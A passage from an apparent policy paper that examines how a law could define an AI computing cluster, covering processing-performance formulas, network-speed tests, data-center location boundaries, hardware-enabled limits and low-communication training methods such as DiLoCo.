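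Multiplying by the bit length cancels the gain from using shorter numbers. BIS gives the example of a chip with a TPP of 4,800, which could do 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either length, because its speed doubles when the bit length halves.

Converting the order's threshold to TPP means multiplying 100 million (10^20 operations per second, expressed in trillions) by 16 bits. The result is 1.6 billion TPP, or about 101,000 H100s, whichever format the owner uses. If the drafters meant 8-bit operations, the equivalent would be 800 million TPP and half as many chips. The government still has to choose a precision, but it does so once, when it sets the threshold, and owners can't choose a more convenient one later.

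BIS designed TPP for single chips, but export rules already use totals across many chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), an exporter could send one recipient chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without applying for an individual license. That is the combined TPP of about 1,700 H100s, or a sixtieth of the 1.6 billion calculated above. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal trade rules, regulations in August 2026 also required license applicants to add up the TPP of each chip. A cluster law could use the same method.

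TPP doesn't fully remove the precision problem. A GB300 accelerator has a TPP of about 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits but 60,000 at 4 bits, because it runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 and the formula offsets only a doubling. Since the highest value counts, about 26,700 of these chips reach 1.6 billion TPP, compared with 40,000 if the law counted only 16-bit operations. This 1.5-fold difference is much smaller than the sixfold one under the order.

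The formula also counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. That may undervalue it, since a developer who can train an equally good model at 8 bits gets twice as much useful work from the same chip. The order's threshold for models does not weight operations by bit length. A cluster of 101,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would complete 10^26 operations in about two weeks at 8 bits or four weeks at 16, but its TPP would be the same in both cases. A government that adopted TPP for clusters would need to weight training operations in the same way to keep the two thresholds consistent.

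The United States has already replaced one measure of peak performance because of a related problem. Until 2006, export controls on computers used "composite theoretical performance", which gave credit for operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that federal agencies concluded this measure had not kept up with changes in computer design and no longer distinguished militarily important machines from ordinary ones. The replacement counted only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. That suited the scientific computing of the time, but it would ignore nearly all the arithmetic an H100 does for AI. Any formula for peak capacity includes a judgment about which operations matter, so a regulator has to be able to revise the formula.

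### What a count of operations leaves out

Two chips with the same TPP can differ greatly in how well they train a model. One reason is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently.

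The SXM version of the H100 does 18% more operations per second than the NVL version, but the NVL has 94 gigabytes of memory to the SXM's 80, and its memory bandwidth is 16% higher. A regulator using TPP would rank the SXM first, although the NVL could be faster for a task limited by memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since recognized that TPP is incomplete. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters applying to sell certain chips to China to also report memory bandwidth and capacity, the speed of connections to other chips, and peak power use.

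Adding up chips also ignores how they are connected, a gap that the order filled with its separate network test.

### Peak speed against achieved speed

No cluster attains its peak capacity, which is the most obvious objection to using peak capacity as the measure of size. Meta achieved about 41% of peak when it trained Llama 3. Clark gives about 46% for Google's PaLM, and he assumed 60% for Nvidia's older A100, based only on anecdotal evidence. If these figures are typical, one cluster could do nearly 50% more training than another with the same peak. The gap may be wider for less mature chips. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, analyzed Huawei's Ascend accelerators and found that only 75% of the theoretical gain from one generation to the next came from an actual increase in hardware performance.

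A law could use measured speed instead, but an owner could deliberately score low. The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a very large set of equations, and its participants want high scores, so they have reason to tune their machines well. An owner who wants to stay below a legal threshold has the opposite incentive and could run the test with poor software or badly chosen settings. The regulator would need its own engineers to repeat the test, and the owner would have to stop using an expensive cluster while they did.

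Achieved speed also depends as much on software as on hardware. If the law measured useful training speed, Salpekar and colleagues would have increased their cluster's legal size by about 80% when they reorganized its 100,000 accelerators, without adding any chips. An owner might then need a license after a software update, or stop needing one after a month of frequent hardware failures.

Peak capacity avoids these problems. It is the same whether the cluster is training a model, serving customers or standing idle, and an owner who has chosen the chips can calculate it before construction. Most chips' peak ratings are public. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, maintain a survey of commercial accelerators based on manufacturers' announced peak speeds and power use. An inspector with a table like this and a verified list of chips could check an owner's figure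 without access to software or confidential data.

Regulators can also have the ratings verified. BIS's 2026 export rule requires an independent laboratory to confirm each shipment's specifications, which it may do by testing a sample. Sampling would also work for a cluster, because chips of one model are nearly identical. It wouldn't work for achieved speed, which depends on how thousands of chips perform together.

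The difference between peak and achieved speed therefore matters less than it first seems. A government that wants to cover clusters able to sustain 4 × 10^19 operations per second can assume 40% utilization and set the threshold at a peak of 10^20. That threshold will be slightly too strict for owners of inefficient chips and too lenient for the best engineers, but the likely error is much smaller than the fourfold range that the order left open for H100s.

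Owners could still understate their chips' speed. The H100's power limit is configurable, and a chip running at lower power is generally slower. A company could claim that its "theoretical maximum" was the speed at the reduced setting, then restore full power after an inspection. A law can prevent this by using the chip's speed at the highest setting its hardware permits. TPP relies on the manufacturer's advertised speed, but chips that a company designs for its own use may have no public data sheet. For these chips, the regulator would have to require the company to declare a speed, then test samples to confirm it.

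## Network speed and topology as the test of what is connected

Executive Order 14110 counted machines as a computing cluster only if they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". Only this test distinguished 100,000 accelerators training a model from 100,000 still in their boxes, even though both groups have the same peak capacity. Applying it requires a map of the network and a rule for measuring each connection.

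### The layers of an AI network

An accelerator sends data over direct links to other chips in the same server or rack, and through a network card and switches to the rest of the building. In Nvidia's recent systems, the direct links are nine times as fast as the network route.

| Layer | H100 cluster, per chip in each direction | GB300 cluster, per chip in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in one server or rack | 3,600 Gbit/s, among 8 chips | 7,200 Gbit/s, among 72 chips |
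| Racks in one building | 400 Gbit/s | 800 Gbit/s |
| Separate buildings | No fixed speed per chip | No fixed speed per chip |

Manufacturers' figures need converting before they can be compared with the order's. Nvidia advertises the H100's direct links at 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. At eight bits to a byte, that is 7,200 Gbit/s in total, or 3,600 each way. Between buildings, all the chips share optical links, often of 400 or 800 Gbit/s each, and the owner installs as many as the work requires.

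Every speed in the table is well above 100 Gbit/s, so the order's threshold can't distinguish a rack from a building. In 2023 the threshold mainly separated AI clusters from ordinary servers, many of which connected at 25 or 100 Gbit/s. The test also doesn't account for the longer delay between buildings, since a fast link counts the same at any distance.

### The order's test as a graph

A chain of fast links is enough to connect two machines, so the test can be described using a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. Each machine or switch is a point, and a line joins two points if the link between them is faster than 100 Gbit/s. Switches have a computing capacity of zero. A cluster is a machine and everything that can be reached from it by following the lines.

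An engineer could apply this test to a data center by starting with any machine, adding every machine or switch linked to it, and then following the links from each of those until nothing new turns up. The engineer would then total the group's peak capacity and repeat the process for any machines left over. The owner has a reportable cluster if any group reaches 10^20 operations per second.

This rule has two odd consequences.

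A single link can merge two large halls into one cluster. Suppose a data center has two halls with 60,000 H100s each and no fast link between them. At 16-bit precision, each hall has a peak of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the order's threshold of 10^20, so the owner has nothing to report. If a technician then connects a switch in one hall to a switch in the other with one 400 Gbit/s cable, every machine can reach every other by fast links, and the owner has a reportable cluster of 120,000 chips. The cable may be there only so that both halls can read the same stored data.

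The speed of each link also does not measure how much traffic the links can carry together. Suppose the owner replaces the 400 Gbit/s cable with 500 cables of exactly 100 Gbit/s. None of them is "over 100", so the halls count as two clusters again, although they can now exchange data 125 times as fast.

### What counts as the speed of a link

The order does not specify where to measure network speed, so the same equipment can pass or fail its test of more than 100 Gbit/s. For example, an eight-chip server with eight ports, each sold as 100 Gbit/s, fails if speed is measured per port but passes if it is measured per server, where the total is 800 Gbit/s.

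| What the regulator measures | Speed | Over 100 Gbit/s? |
|---|---|---|
| Data through one port, one direction | 100 Gbit/s | No |
| Signal through one port, with the extra bits that keep sender and receiver in step | about 103 Gbit/s | Yes |
| Data through one port, both directions | 200 Gbit/s | Yes |
| Data through the whole server, one direction | 800 Gbit/s | Yes |

Engineers would call this a 100 Gbit/s network, so it most naturally reads as falling just below the threshold of "over 100". Standard equipment goes from 100 to 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s. In practice, "over 100" therefore means 200 or more, and the 2024 redraft's threshold of 300 means 400 or more. A threshold midway between two standard speeds, such as 300, at least avoids disputes about equipment that runs at exactly the threshold speed.

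The redraft left the other questions open. The Federal Register text defines "company", "training" and "United States", but not "machine" or "transitively connected", and it gives no method for measuring speed.

Measuring network speed per machine would make the result depend on how many chips the machine contains. An eight-chip server needs more than 12.5 Gbit/s per chip to exceed 100 Gbit/s in total. If a 72-chip rack counts as one machine, it needs only about 1.4 Gbit/s per chip, and almost any rack would pass.

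Owners could evade a definition that measures speed per port or per cable. Many 400 Gbit/s ports can run as four 100 Gbit/s links, and operators sometimes set them up this way for ordinary reasons, such as connecting more machines to one switch. An owner who rebuilt a whole network this way would keep the same total capacity and have no link over 100 Gbit/s. This would take considerable work because the network would need four times as many separate paths, but it would put a cluster of any size outside the definition.

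The speed available to each chip also depends on how many chips are using the shared switches. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, where the top layer of switches has less capacity than the layers below, one chip sending data to another pod could use its whole 400 Gbit/s connection. If every chip did so at once, each would get a seventh of that, or about 57 Gbit/s. The eight pods therefore count as one cluster if the test uses the cables' rated speed, but as eight if it uses the speed each chip gets when all of them are sending.

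The phrase "data center networking" adds to the uncertainty. Google connects the chips in a pod of TPUs, its own accelerators, by direct links, and uses "data center network" for the separate, slower system that connects pods. By that usage, the fastest connections in Google's clusters wouldn't count as data center networking.

It is also unclear whether machines count as connected when cables join them but software blocks traffic between them. A cloud company may block traffic this way when it rents parts of one hall to several customers. Treating the machines as connected is safer, because an operator can lift a software block in minutes, but it would make the cloud company the owner of a very large cluster that no customer could use as a whole.

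### How much speed training needs

Whether 100 Gbit/s is fast depends on how much data the machines have to exchange. In data-parallel training, copies of the model exchange gradients. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full set of gradients takes up 2 terabytes if each is stored in 2 bytes.

A common method arranges the participants in a ring. Each cuts its gradients into pieces and passes them to its neighbor. The pieces go around once so that the participants can add them up, and a second time so that everyone receives the result. With N participants, each one sends

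2 × (N − 1)/N × 2 terabytes,

which approaches 4 terabytes as N grows. That is 32,000 gigabits. Through a single connection it takes 320 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, 107 seconds at 300 and 80 seconds at 400. If training needs an exchange every few seconds, none of these speeds is close to adequate.

But a participant this large has many connections, because a trillion-parameter model in training fills hundreds of H100s, each with its own network card. With 512 links working in parallel, the 320 seconds falls to about 0.6 seconds. The number of parallel links can change the result by a factor of several hundred, compared with a factor of three for the difference between 100 and 300 Gbit/s, but it isn't part of the order's definition.

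By the same arithmetic, two halls need little capacity between them. Each hall can first average the gradients of its own copies and then exchange a single set with the other. With two participants, the formula gives 2 terabytes each way. At one exchange every six seconds, the interval estimated for Llama 3, the halls need about 2.7 terabits per second (Tbit/s, or thousands of gigabits per second) if the chips can keep computing during the exchange. That is seven 400 Gbit/s cables. If the chips have to wait and the owner accepts a delay of a tenth of the interval, the halls need 27 Tbit/s, or 67 cables.

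The network cards in a hall of 60,000 H100s have a combined speed of 24,000 Tbit/s. The two halls can train one model over a connection with about a thousandth of that capacity. The traffic between them depends on the size of the model and how often the copies exchange gradients, so it would be the same for halls of 6,000 chips. This supports the order's decision to count halls joined by a fairly slow connection as one cluster. A single 400 Gbit/s cable would be too slow for this model, though, because each exchange would take 40 seconds and the chips would be idle most of the time.

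The calculation assumes that each copy of the model stays within one hall, because traffic between the parts of a single copy is much heavier than traffic between copies.

### Tests that measure the whole network

A regulator could instead measure the total capacity between groups of machines. For each way of dividing the machines into two groups, it would add up the speeds of all the links between the groups. The division with the lowest total is called the narrowest cut. The search has to exclude divisions that isolate only a few machines, usually by considering only equal halves, because otherwise the narrowest cut would just be the cable to one server.

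Dividing this total by the cluster's peak operations per second gives bandwidth per unit of compute, which indicates how well the network can supply the chips with data. A third approach defines a cluster by the network's own boundaries, as all the machines in one pod or one switched fabric (a set of switches that works as a single network).

A fat tree network has layers of switches, with enough capacity at each layer for every machine to send at full speed at once. Meta's network is a fat tree with less capacity at the top layer. Google connects its TPUs in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip has direct links to six neighbors. Chips on one face of the grid link to chips on the opposite face, and messages between distant chips pass through the ones in between.

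A TPU v4 pod, an older design, has 4,096 chips in a 16 × 16 × 16 grid, with links of 400 Gbit/s each way. Cutting the grid in half severs 512 links, 256 in the middle and 256 that wrap around, which together carry about 205 Tbit/s each way. In a fat tree of 4,096 H100s with one 400 Gbit/s connection each, half the chips can send to the other half at about 819 Tbit/s.

| Network | Chips | Narrowest cut between halves | Cut per trillion 16-bit operations per second |
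|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed fat tree of H100s | 4,096 | 819 Tbit/s | 0.20 Gbit/s |
| TPU v4 torus | 4,096 | 205 Tbit/s | 0.18 Gbit/s |
| Meta's Llama 3 cluster | about 24,000 | about 700 Tbit/s | 0.03 Gbit/s |

The torus has low total capacity, but relative to the computing speed of its chips, which are slower than H100s, it is almost as well connected as the full-speed fat tree. Under a legal minimum of 500 Tbit/s, Meta's system would count as one cluster and Google's pod would not. A minimum of 0.1 Gbit/s per trillion operations per second would reverse these classifications.

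Meta's experience counts against the second rule. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 of these chips, more than five pods' worth, so the top layer's limited bandwidth did not stop the pods from working as one machine. Any ratio strict enough to treat the pods as separate clusters would have missed a cluster that trained one of the leading models of 2024. The ratio also falls when an owner adds chips without adding cables between halls, so the owner could escape the definition by making the cluster larger.

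An absolute limit on the total bandwidth between halls fits data-parallel training better, because the traffic between halls depends on the model. But 500 Tbit/s is far too high. A limit of 1 Tbit/s, for example, would treat two halls as one cluster if they were joined by three 400 Gbit/s cables or by 500 cables of 100 Gbit/s, but not if they were joined by a single 400 Gbit/s cable. It would also remove the incentive to split ports, since four 100 Gbit/s links have the same total bandwidth as one 400 Gbit/s link. The government would have to revise the limit as models grew or developers found ways to exchange less data.

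Pods are easier to identify than cuts, but manufacturers and owners decide what counts as a pod. Nvidia has sold "SuperPODs" of 256 H100s. Meta's pods have 3,072, and a pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs has 9,216 chips with a combined peak of about 4.3 × 10^19 operations per second at 8 bits. An owner could connect dozens of Ironwood pods in one building through Google's data center network without any single pod reaching 10^20.

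The term "switched fabric" has a clearer technical meaning, and it would count Meta's eight pods as one cluster. It fits a torus poorly, because most messages there pass from chip to chip without a conventional switch. Some fabrics also have size limits unrelated to training. A single subnet of InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, has addresses for only about 49,000 devices, so an owner with 100,000 networked H100s would need several subnets and could claim to have several clusters.

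Google builds a TPU v4 pod from 64 blocks of 64 chips, joined by optical switches. Operators can use software to split the pod into smaller toruses or rejoin them. If a law defined a cluster by its current connections, the cluster's size would change with each reconfiguration, so the law should instead use the largest arrangement that the installed equipment allows.

All of these tests are harder for an outsider to check than a count of chips. A full-speed fat-tree network that connects 100,000 accelerators through three layers of switches has about 300,000 links. An inspector can't trace them all, and the owner can move some after the visit. Before construction, the regulator would depend on the owner's network plan, which may change when the owner changes the choice of chips. Counting the links between two halls is more practical, because they usually run along a few known routes.

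### The bandwidth test in export controls

The United States had already tried a legal test based on connection speed for individual chips. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a license to export a chip to China if the chip could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips and scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic performance. The score was calculated in much the same way as the later TPP measure.

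This rule had already settled most of the questions that the executive order left open a year later. BIS added up the speeds of all of a chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, but left out traffic to its working memory. It used the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. It also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the listed speed, so a seller couldn't avoid the rule by lowering a setting that the buyer could raise again. The listed speed, 600 gigabytes per second, is 4,800 Gbit/s in the order's units.

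The rule tested connection speed because fast links make chips well suited to working together in data centers and supercomputers, as Fortune (2023) explained. But it covered only chips that exceeded its limits on both computing speed and connection speed, so a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing either one. Nvidia reduced connection speed. Its A800, made for Chinese customers, transferred 400 gigabytes per second where the A100 transferred 600, according to a distributor's specifications reported in The Express Tribune, while its computing speed stayed the same. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted by Euronews (2022) said the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia later made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links.

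Nvidia had slowed only the direct links between chips in a server. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, each chip still had a 400 Gbit/s network card. The servers would easily have passed the order's network test, although BIS had treated the same chips as too poorly connected to need export controls. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to reduce and hide the traffic between chips, and the model was competitive with the best American ones of the time.

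The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had dropped the transfer rate test by then. In October 2023 it reported that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones inside it. The new rule relied on total processing performance (TPP) and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed an export license whatever its connection speed. The A800 scores about 5,000 and the H800 about 15,800, so their slower links no longer exempted them.

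BIS used performance density to control chips that stayed below 4,800, because it wanted to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the concern as workarounds that "string them together". BIS still worried about chips working in groups, but it now judged that risk by the properties of each chip instead of the links between chips.

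Nvidia had to design and sell a special chip to get below the 2022 limit of 600 gigabytes per second. A speed threshold for clusters would be easier to evade, because a cluster's owner could reconfigure ports or remove cables. But slower connections would reduce the cluster's performance, and the loss would be large if the threshold were set at the speed training needs. The 2022 limit was too high to have this effect, since developers could train well below it.

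### Fixing the boundary in the hardware

Laws usually describe a network that the owner has already designed, but researchers at RAND, a US research organization, proposed building a limit on connections into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales et al., 2024) examines technical features that could justify exempting some advanced chips from export controls. One is the "fixed set", a group of chips that can communicate at high speed only with each other.

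*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible design in which the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each one to connect only with others in the same pod. Links inside the pod run at full speed, while communication with anything outside is very slow. A secure hardware component certifies the connections. The chips also test for changes, such as altered internal software or an extra chip, and stop working if they detect one.

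The manufacturer decides in advance which points in the graph can have fast lines between them. The product's design would then determine the size of a cluster, so a regulator could know the size before the building exists. An owner with a hundred pods would have a hundred clusters, counted separately because no fast lines connect one pod to another.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a more flexible version, with an adjustable cap on the number of chips that may connect or on the total bandwidth between them. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, which other chips check before exchanging data with it. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorize a higher cap. This would suit licensing, because the government could raise the cap when it approved a larger cluster. Broken chips would also be easier to replace than in a fixed set.

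Enforcement is difficult because each network card or switch has information only about the devices directly attached to it. Management software often has a full map of the network, but an owner could tamper with the software, and it differs between suppliers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and controlling who receives the keys. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic to the server's main processor, but its direct links to other chips would probably need similar circuits.

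Separate devices could also monitor the traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues consider network taps, which intercept this data so that inspectors can compare it with the owner's account of the cluster's activity. Taps might work with existing chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware around them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) develops a design of this kind, with a dedicated processor and a secure enclosure for each accelerator. Unlike a map of the cables, these tools could also show whether two connected halls are training together.

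The single fast link remains a problem. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who compromised a few devices could use them as a bridge to carry averaged gradients between pods while all the other chips obeyed the limit. They leave open how large a pod should be and how much outside communication to allow. With a total of 10 Gbit/s between two pods, each exchange for the trillion-parameter model would take about 27 minutes. That would be too slow for a run that exchanges gradients every six seconds, but workable for a method that needs only a few exchanges a day.

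## One building, one campus or several linked sites

Executive Order 14110 required a cluster's machines to be connected by fast links and "physically co-located in a single datacenter", which could mean one building or a whole campus. The 2024 redraft dropped the co-location requirement. Since the order, developers have begun to link sites hundreds of miles apart.

### What "a single datacenter" covers

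Pilz and Heim quote the 2021 international standard ISO/IEC 22237-1, which defines a data center as "a structure, or group of structures" for the centralized housing, interconnection and operation of computing equipment. A campus of four buildings could therefore count as one data center. But if each building has its own power and cooling, each also fits the definition on its own, so the campus could count as four. The word "centralized" seems to exclude buildings in different cities, but the definition sets no maximum distance.

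The word "co-located" leaves unclear whether a campus of several buildings counts as one data center. The order presumably used the word in its ordinary sense of being in the same place, rather than in the industry's sense, where one company runs a building and houses other companies' computers in it. If an owner's four buildings reached 10^20 operations per second only when added together, the owner would have had a reportable cluster only if the campus counted as one data center rather than four.

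### Four possible boundaries

A law could replace the phrase with a clearer boundary, such as a single building, adjoining land, a shared grid connection or common ownership.

A building is easy to identify, but it has little to do with how the machines work together. Meta's largest clusters already span several buildings. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the opposite approach, a two-story design that shortens the cables and allows hundreds of thousands of accelerators on a single network. If the law counted buildings, the same hardware would count as one cluster in a two-story building but two if it were split between two low buildings.

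*Trends in AI Supercomputers* treats all the AI chips on a "contiguous campus" as one system. It rejects a single-building definition because well-connected chips may span several buildings. It also considers a fixed distance, such as two or five miles, but the precise location of most systems was unknown. Another option was to set no distance limit and include any system capable of training large models, but that would have required details of the networks between sites, which owners almost never publish. The campus definition was also hard to apply. The paper marks 20 entries as possibly spanning several campuses and another 8 as probably doing so.

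A regulator could demand the addresses and network plans that these researchers lacked, which would make a fixed distance workable. But there is no engineering reason to prefer two miles to five or fifty. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through optical fiber, so five miles adds roughly 40 microseconds each way. That is negligible in a training run that exchanges gradients every few seconds. Adjoining land is at least a familiar legal concept, although the definition would have to specify whether a public road divides a campus in two.

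Defining a cluster by its shared grid connection would give the regulator early notice, because requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) by the research group Epoch AI. This boundary fails where a site generates its own electricity. Two very large data centers, Meta's Orion and xAI's Colossus, relied on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power in their first stages. A campus can also have several grid connections, or share one with an unrelated factory.

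A common-ownership test applies wherever the computers are, but the law must specify what the owner has to own. Pilz and Heim estimate that about 40% of data centers are colocation facilities, where the building and the computers belong to different companies. The computers' owner may also rent them to someone else. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart and presents them as one logical cluster. Control of what that cluster needs is split among WhiteFibre, which sells the service; QTS, whose facilities house it; Zayo, which supplies the fiber; and the enterprise customers that use the chips.

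Of the four tests, adjoining land is the best for identifying a physical site. It includes neighboring buildings that work together, an owner can apply it before construction, and an inspector can check it against property records. It doesn't help with distant sites used together to train one model.

### How developers train across sites

Google has used several data centers for Gemini, but outsiders can't tell whether they would count as one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that the distances between the data centers used for Gemini 1.5 are not public. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, each processing part of the data. These buildings could all have been on one campus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, however, lists Google DeepMind and OpenAI as developers that have trained large models with chips on several campuses.

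Microsoft connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fiber network, although they are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* calls each Fairwater data center a "single, coherent cluster". But in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". A regulator could cite these announcements to count the two sites as either one cluster or two.

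Microsoft spread the sites out because it could not easily get enough land and power in one place. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said the largest models now need the infrastructure of several data centers. Neither announcement names a model trained across both sites. Microsoft announced the connection in November 2025 but finished the Wisconsin data center only in 2026, as the Russian-language news site ServerNews reported in *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). The network also lets Microsoft assign separate jobs to whichever site has free chips. A fast connection is therefore evidence only that two sites could train a model together.

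Epoch AI's study of power models a single training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million accelerators, with a combined capacity of 2 × 10^22 operations per second. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network would connect them.

In this plan, the sites train copies of a model with 72 trillion parameters and exchange gradients after every step, as in synchronous training. Each step takes about 5 seconds. Epoch AI allows 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. Signals take only 24 milliseconds to cover the whole network. Most of the remaining time goes to sending the gradients, which requires about 6 million Gbit/s between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic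 cable.

The fiber and switches for the 23-site network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the estimated $90 billion for the data centers without their AI chips. The main obstacles are practical. A long network adds points of failure and complicates the software, and the owner needs permits in many states. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus for as long as they can get enough power there, and to spread out mainly at scales above 10 gigawatts. Nobody has built the 23-site network. In the closest test that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart in May 2025.

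### Many local steps, then one exchange

Epoch AI's plan keeps the usual data exchange after every training step, which requires an enormous network. Low-communication training has the sites exchange data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

Suppose M sites start with the same parameters, θ. Each site trains its own copy on different data for H steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare where they started with where they ended up, and average the differences:

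Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

Here θ₁ is the first site's parameters after its H steps, θ₂ the second site's, and so on. In the simplest version, the new shared parameters are θ − Δ, which is the average of all the copies. DiLoCo gets better results by also carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates. Every site then replaces its copy with the new shared parameters and starts again. If H is 500, the sites exchange data one five-hundredth as often as they would if they did so after every step.

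The original method still made every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this wait. Its method divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at each step, in rotation. A central program combined the fragments from whichever sites were ready, while every site continued training. A site that broke down could rejoin later with the current parameters.

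The experiments tested the method on a model with 5 billion parameters, divided among eight groups of chips, and simulated the failures that would occur with 1.2 million chips. The system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional method that could also keep training with fewer chips. Average scores on text tests were almost identical, at 69.8 and 69.7. The experiments used only thousands of real chips, so they estimate the effect of failures among a million chips but don't prove that anyone could operate a system that large.

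*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulated requirement of 0.84 Gbit/s of network capacity across eight data centers, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization over the same kind of network.

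*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to computers with different owners. It describes training a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with up to 20 in any one round, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. They trained separately for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5% of the time computing.

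Each participant kept the exchange this short by sending only 64 of every 4,096 values in its update, each stored in 2 bits, and saving the remainder to add to later updates. This made each exchange 146 times smaller. The participants also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent full 32-bit gradients at every step.

The model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Meta used nearly twice as much training data, although differences in data quality make the comparison imprecise.

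The run was far smaller than frontier training runs. It took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. That total is an eightieth of the largest Llama 3 run and about a two-hundredth of the order's threshold for models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 1,000 times as much computation to train as the largest internet-based runs. The computation used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

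These methods make it technically possible to split a large training run across separate sites, but they also lose some efficiency. Epoch AI cites research in which training with the original DiLoCo across eight groups reduced quality as much as cutting the training computation by a third. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found little or no loss with eight groups, but their largest model in those comparisons had 9 billion parameters.

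Splitting training across sites is probably less of a disadvantage for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its scores. Separate computers can generate the attempts using a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't need to exchange data constantly. When the startup Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, the computers generating attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to track who trains frontier models, but that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder.

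### What the location test changes

If a law includes the single-data-center test, distant sites always count separately. If it uses only a network test, a cluster can span several states, as long as the links between sites are fast enough and the law treats them as data center networking. The table applies both versions to the systems described above, using the 2024 redraft's minimum of 300 Gbit/s as the network test.

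| System | Clusters with the location test | Clusters with only the network test |
|---|---|---|
| Several buildings on one campus, with fast links | One or several, depending on the meaning of "datacenter" | One |
| Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites | Two | Probably one |
| Epoch AI's modeled network | 23 | One |
| Google's test across four regions | At least four | Four or more, if the links were no faster than the run required |
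| Covenant-72B | At least one for each location | At least one for each location |

The capacity threshold determines whether the location test matters in practice. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's network would have about 110,000 accelerators and a capacity of roughly 6 × 10^20 operations per second, so all 23 sites would exceed the order's threshold of 10^20. The government would learn about the same hardware whether it received one report or 23. But a law meant for only the very largest clusters might set its threshold at 10^22. The network as a whole would have twice that capacity, while no single site would come close, so the location test would determine whether the law applied at all.

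Without a location test, the definition needs some other limit to keep it from covering too much. Microsoft says its Atlanta site is connected to older AI supercomputers and the rest of its worldwide cloud. If all those links were fast enough, Microsoft's whole fleet could count as one cluster. Fast links also connect different companies' networks, so a literal reading might combine hardware that no single company could use together.

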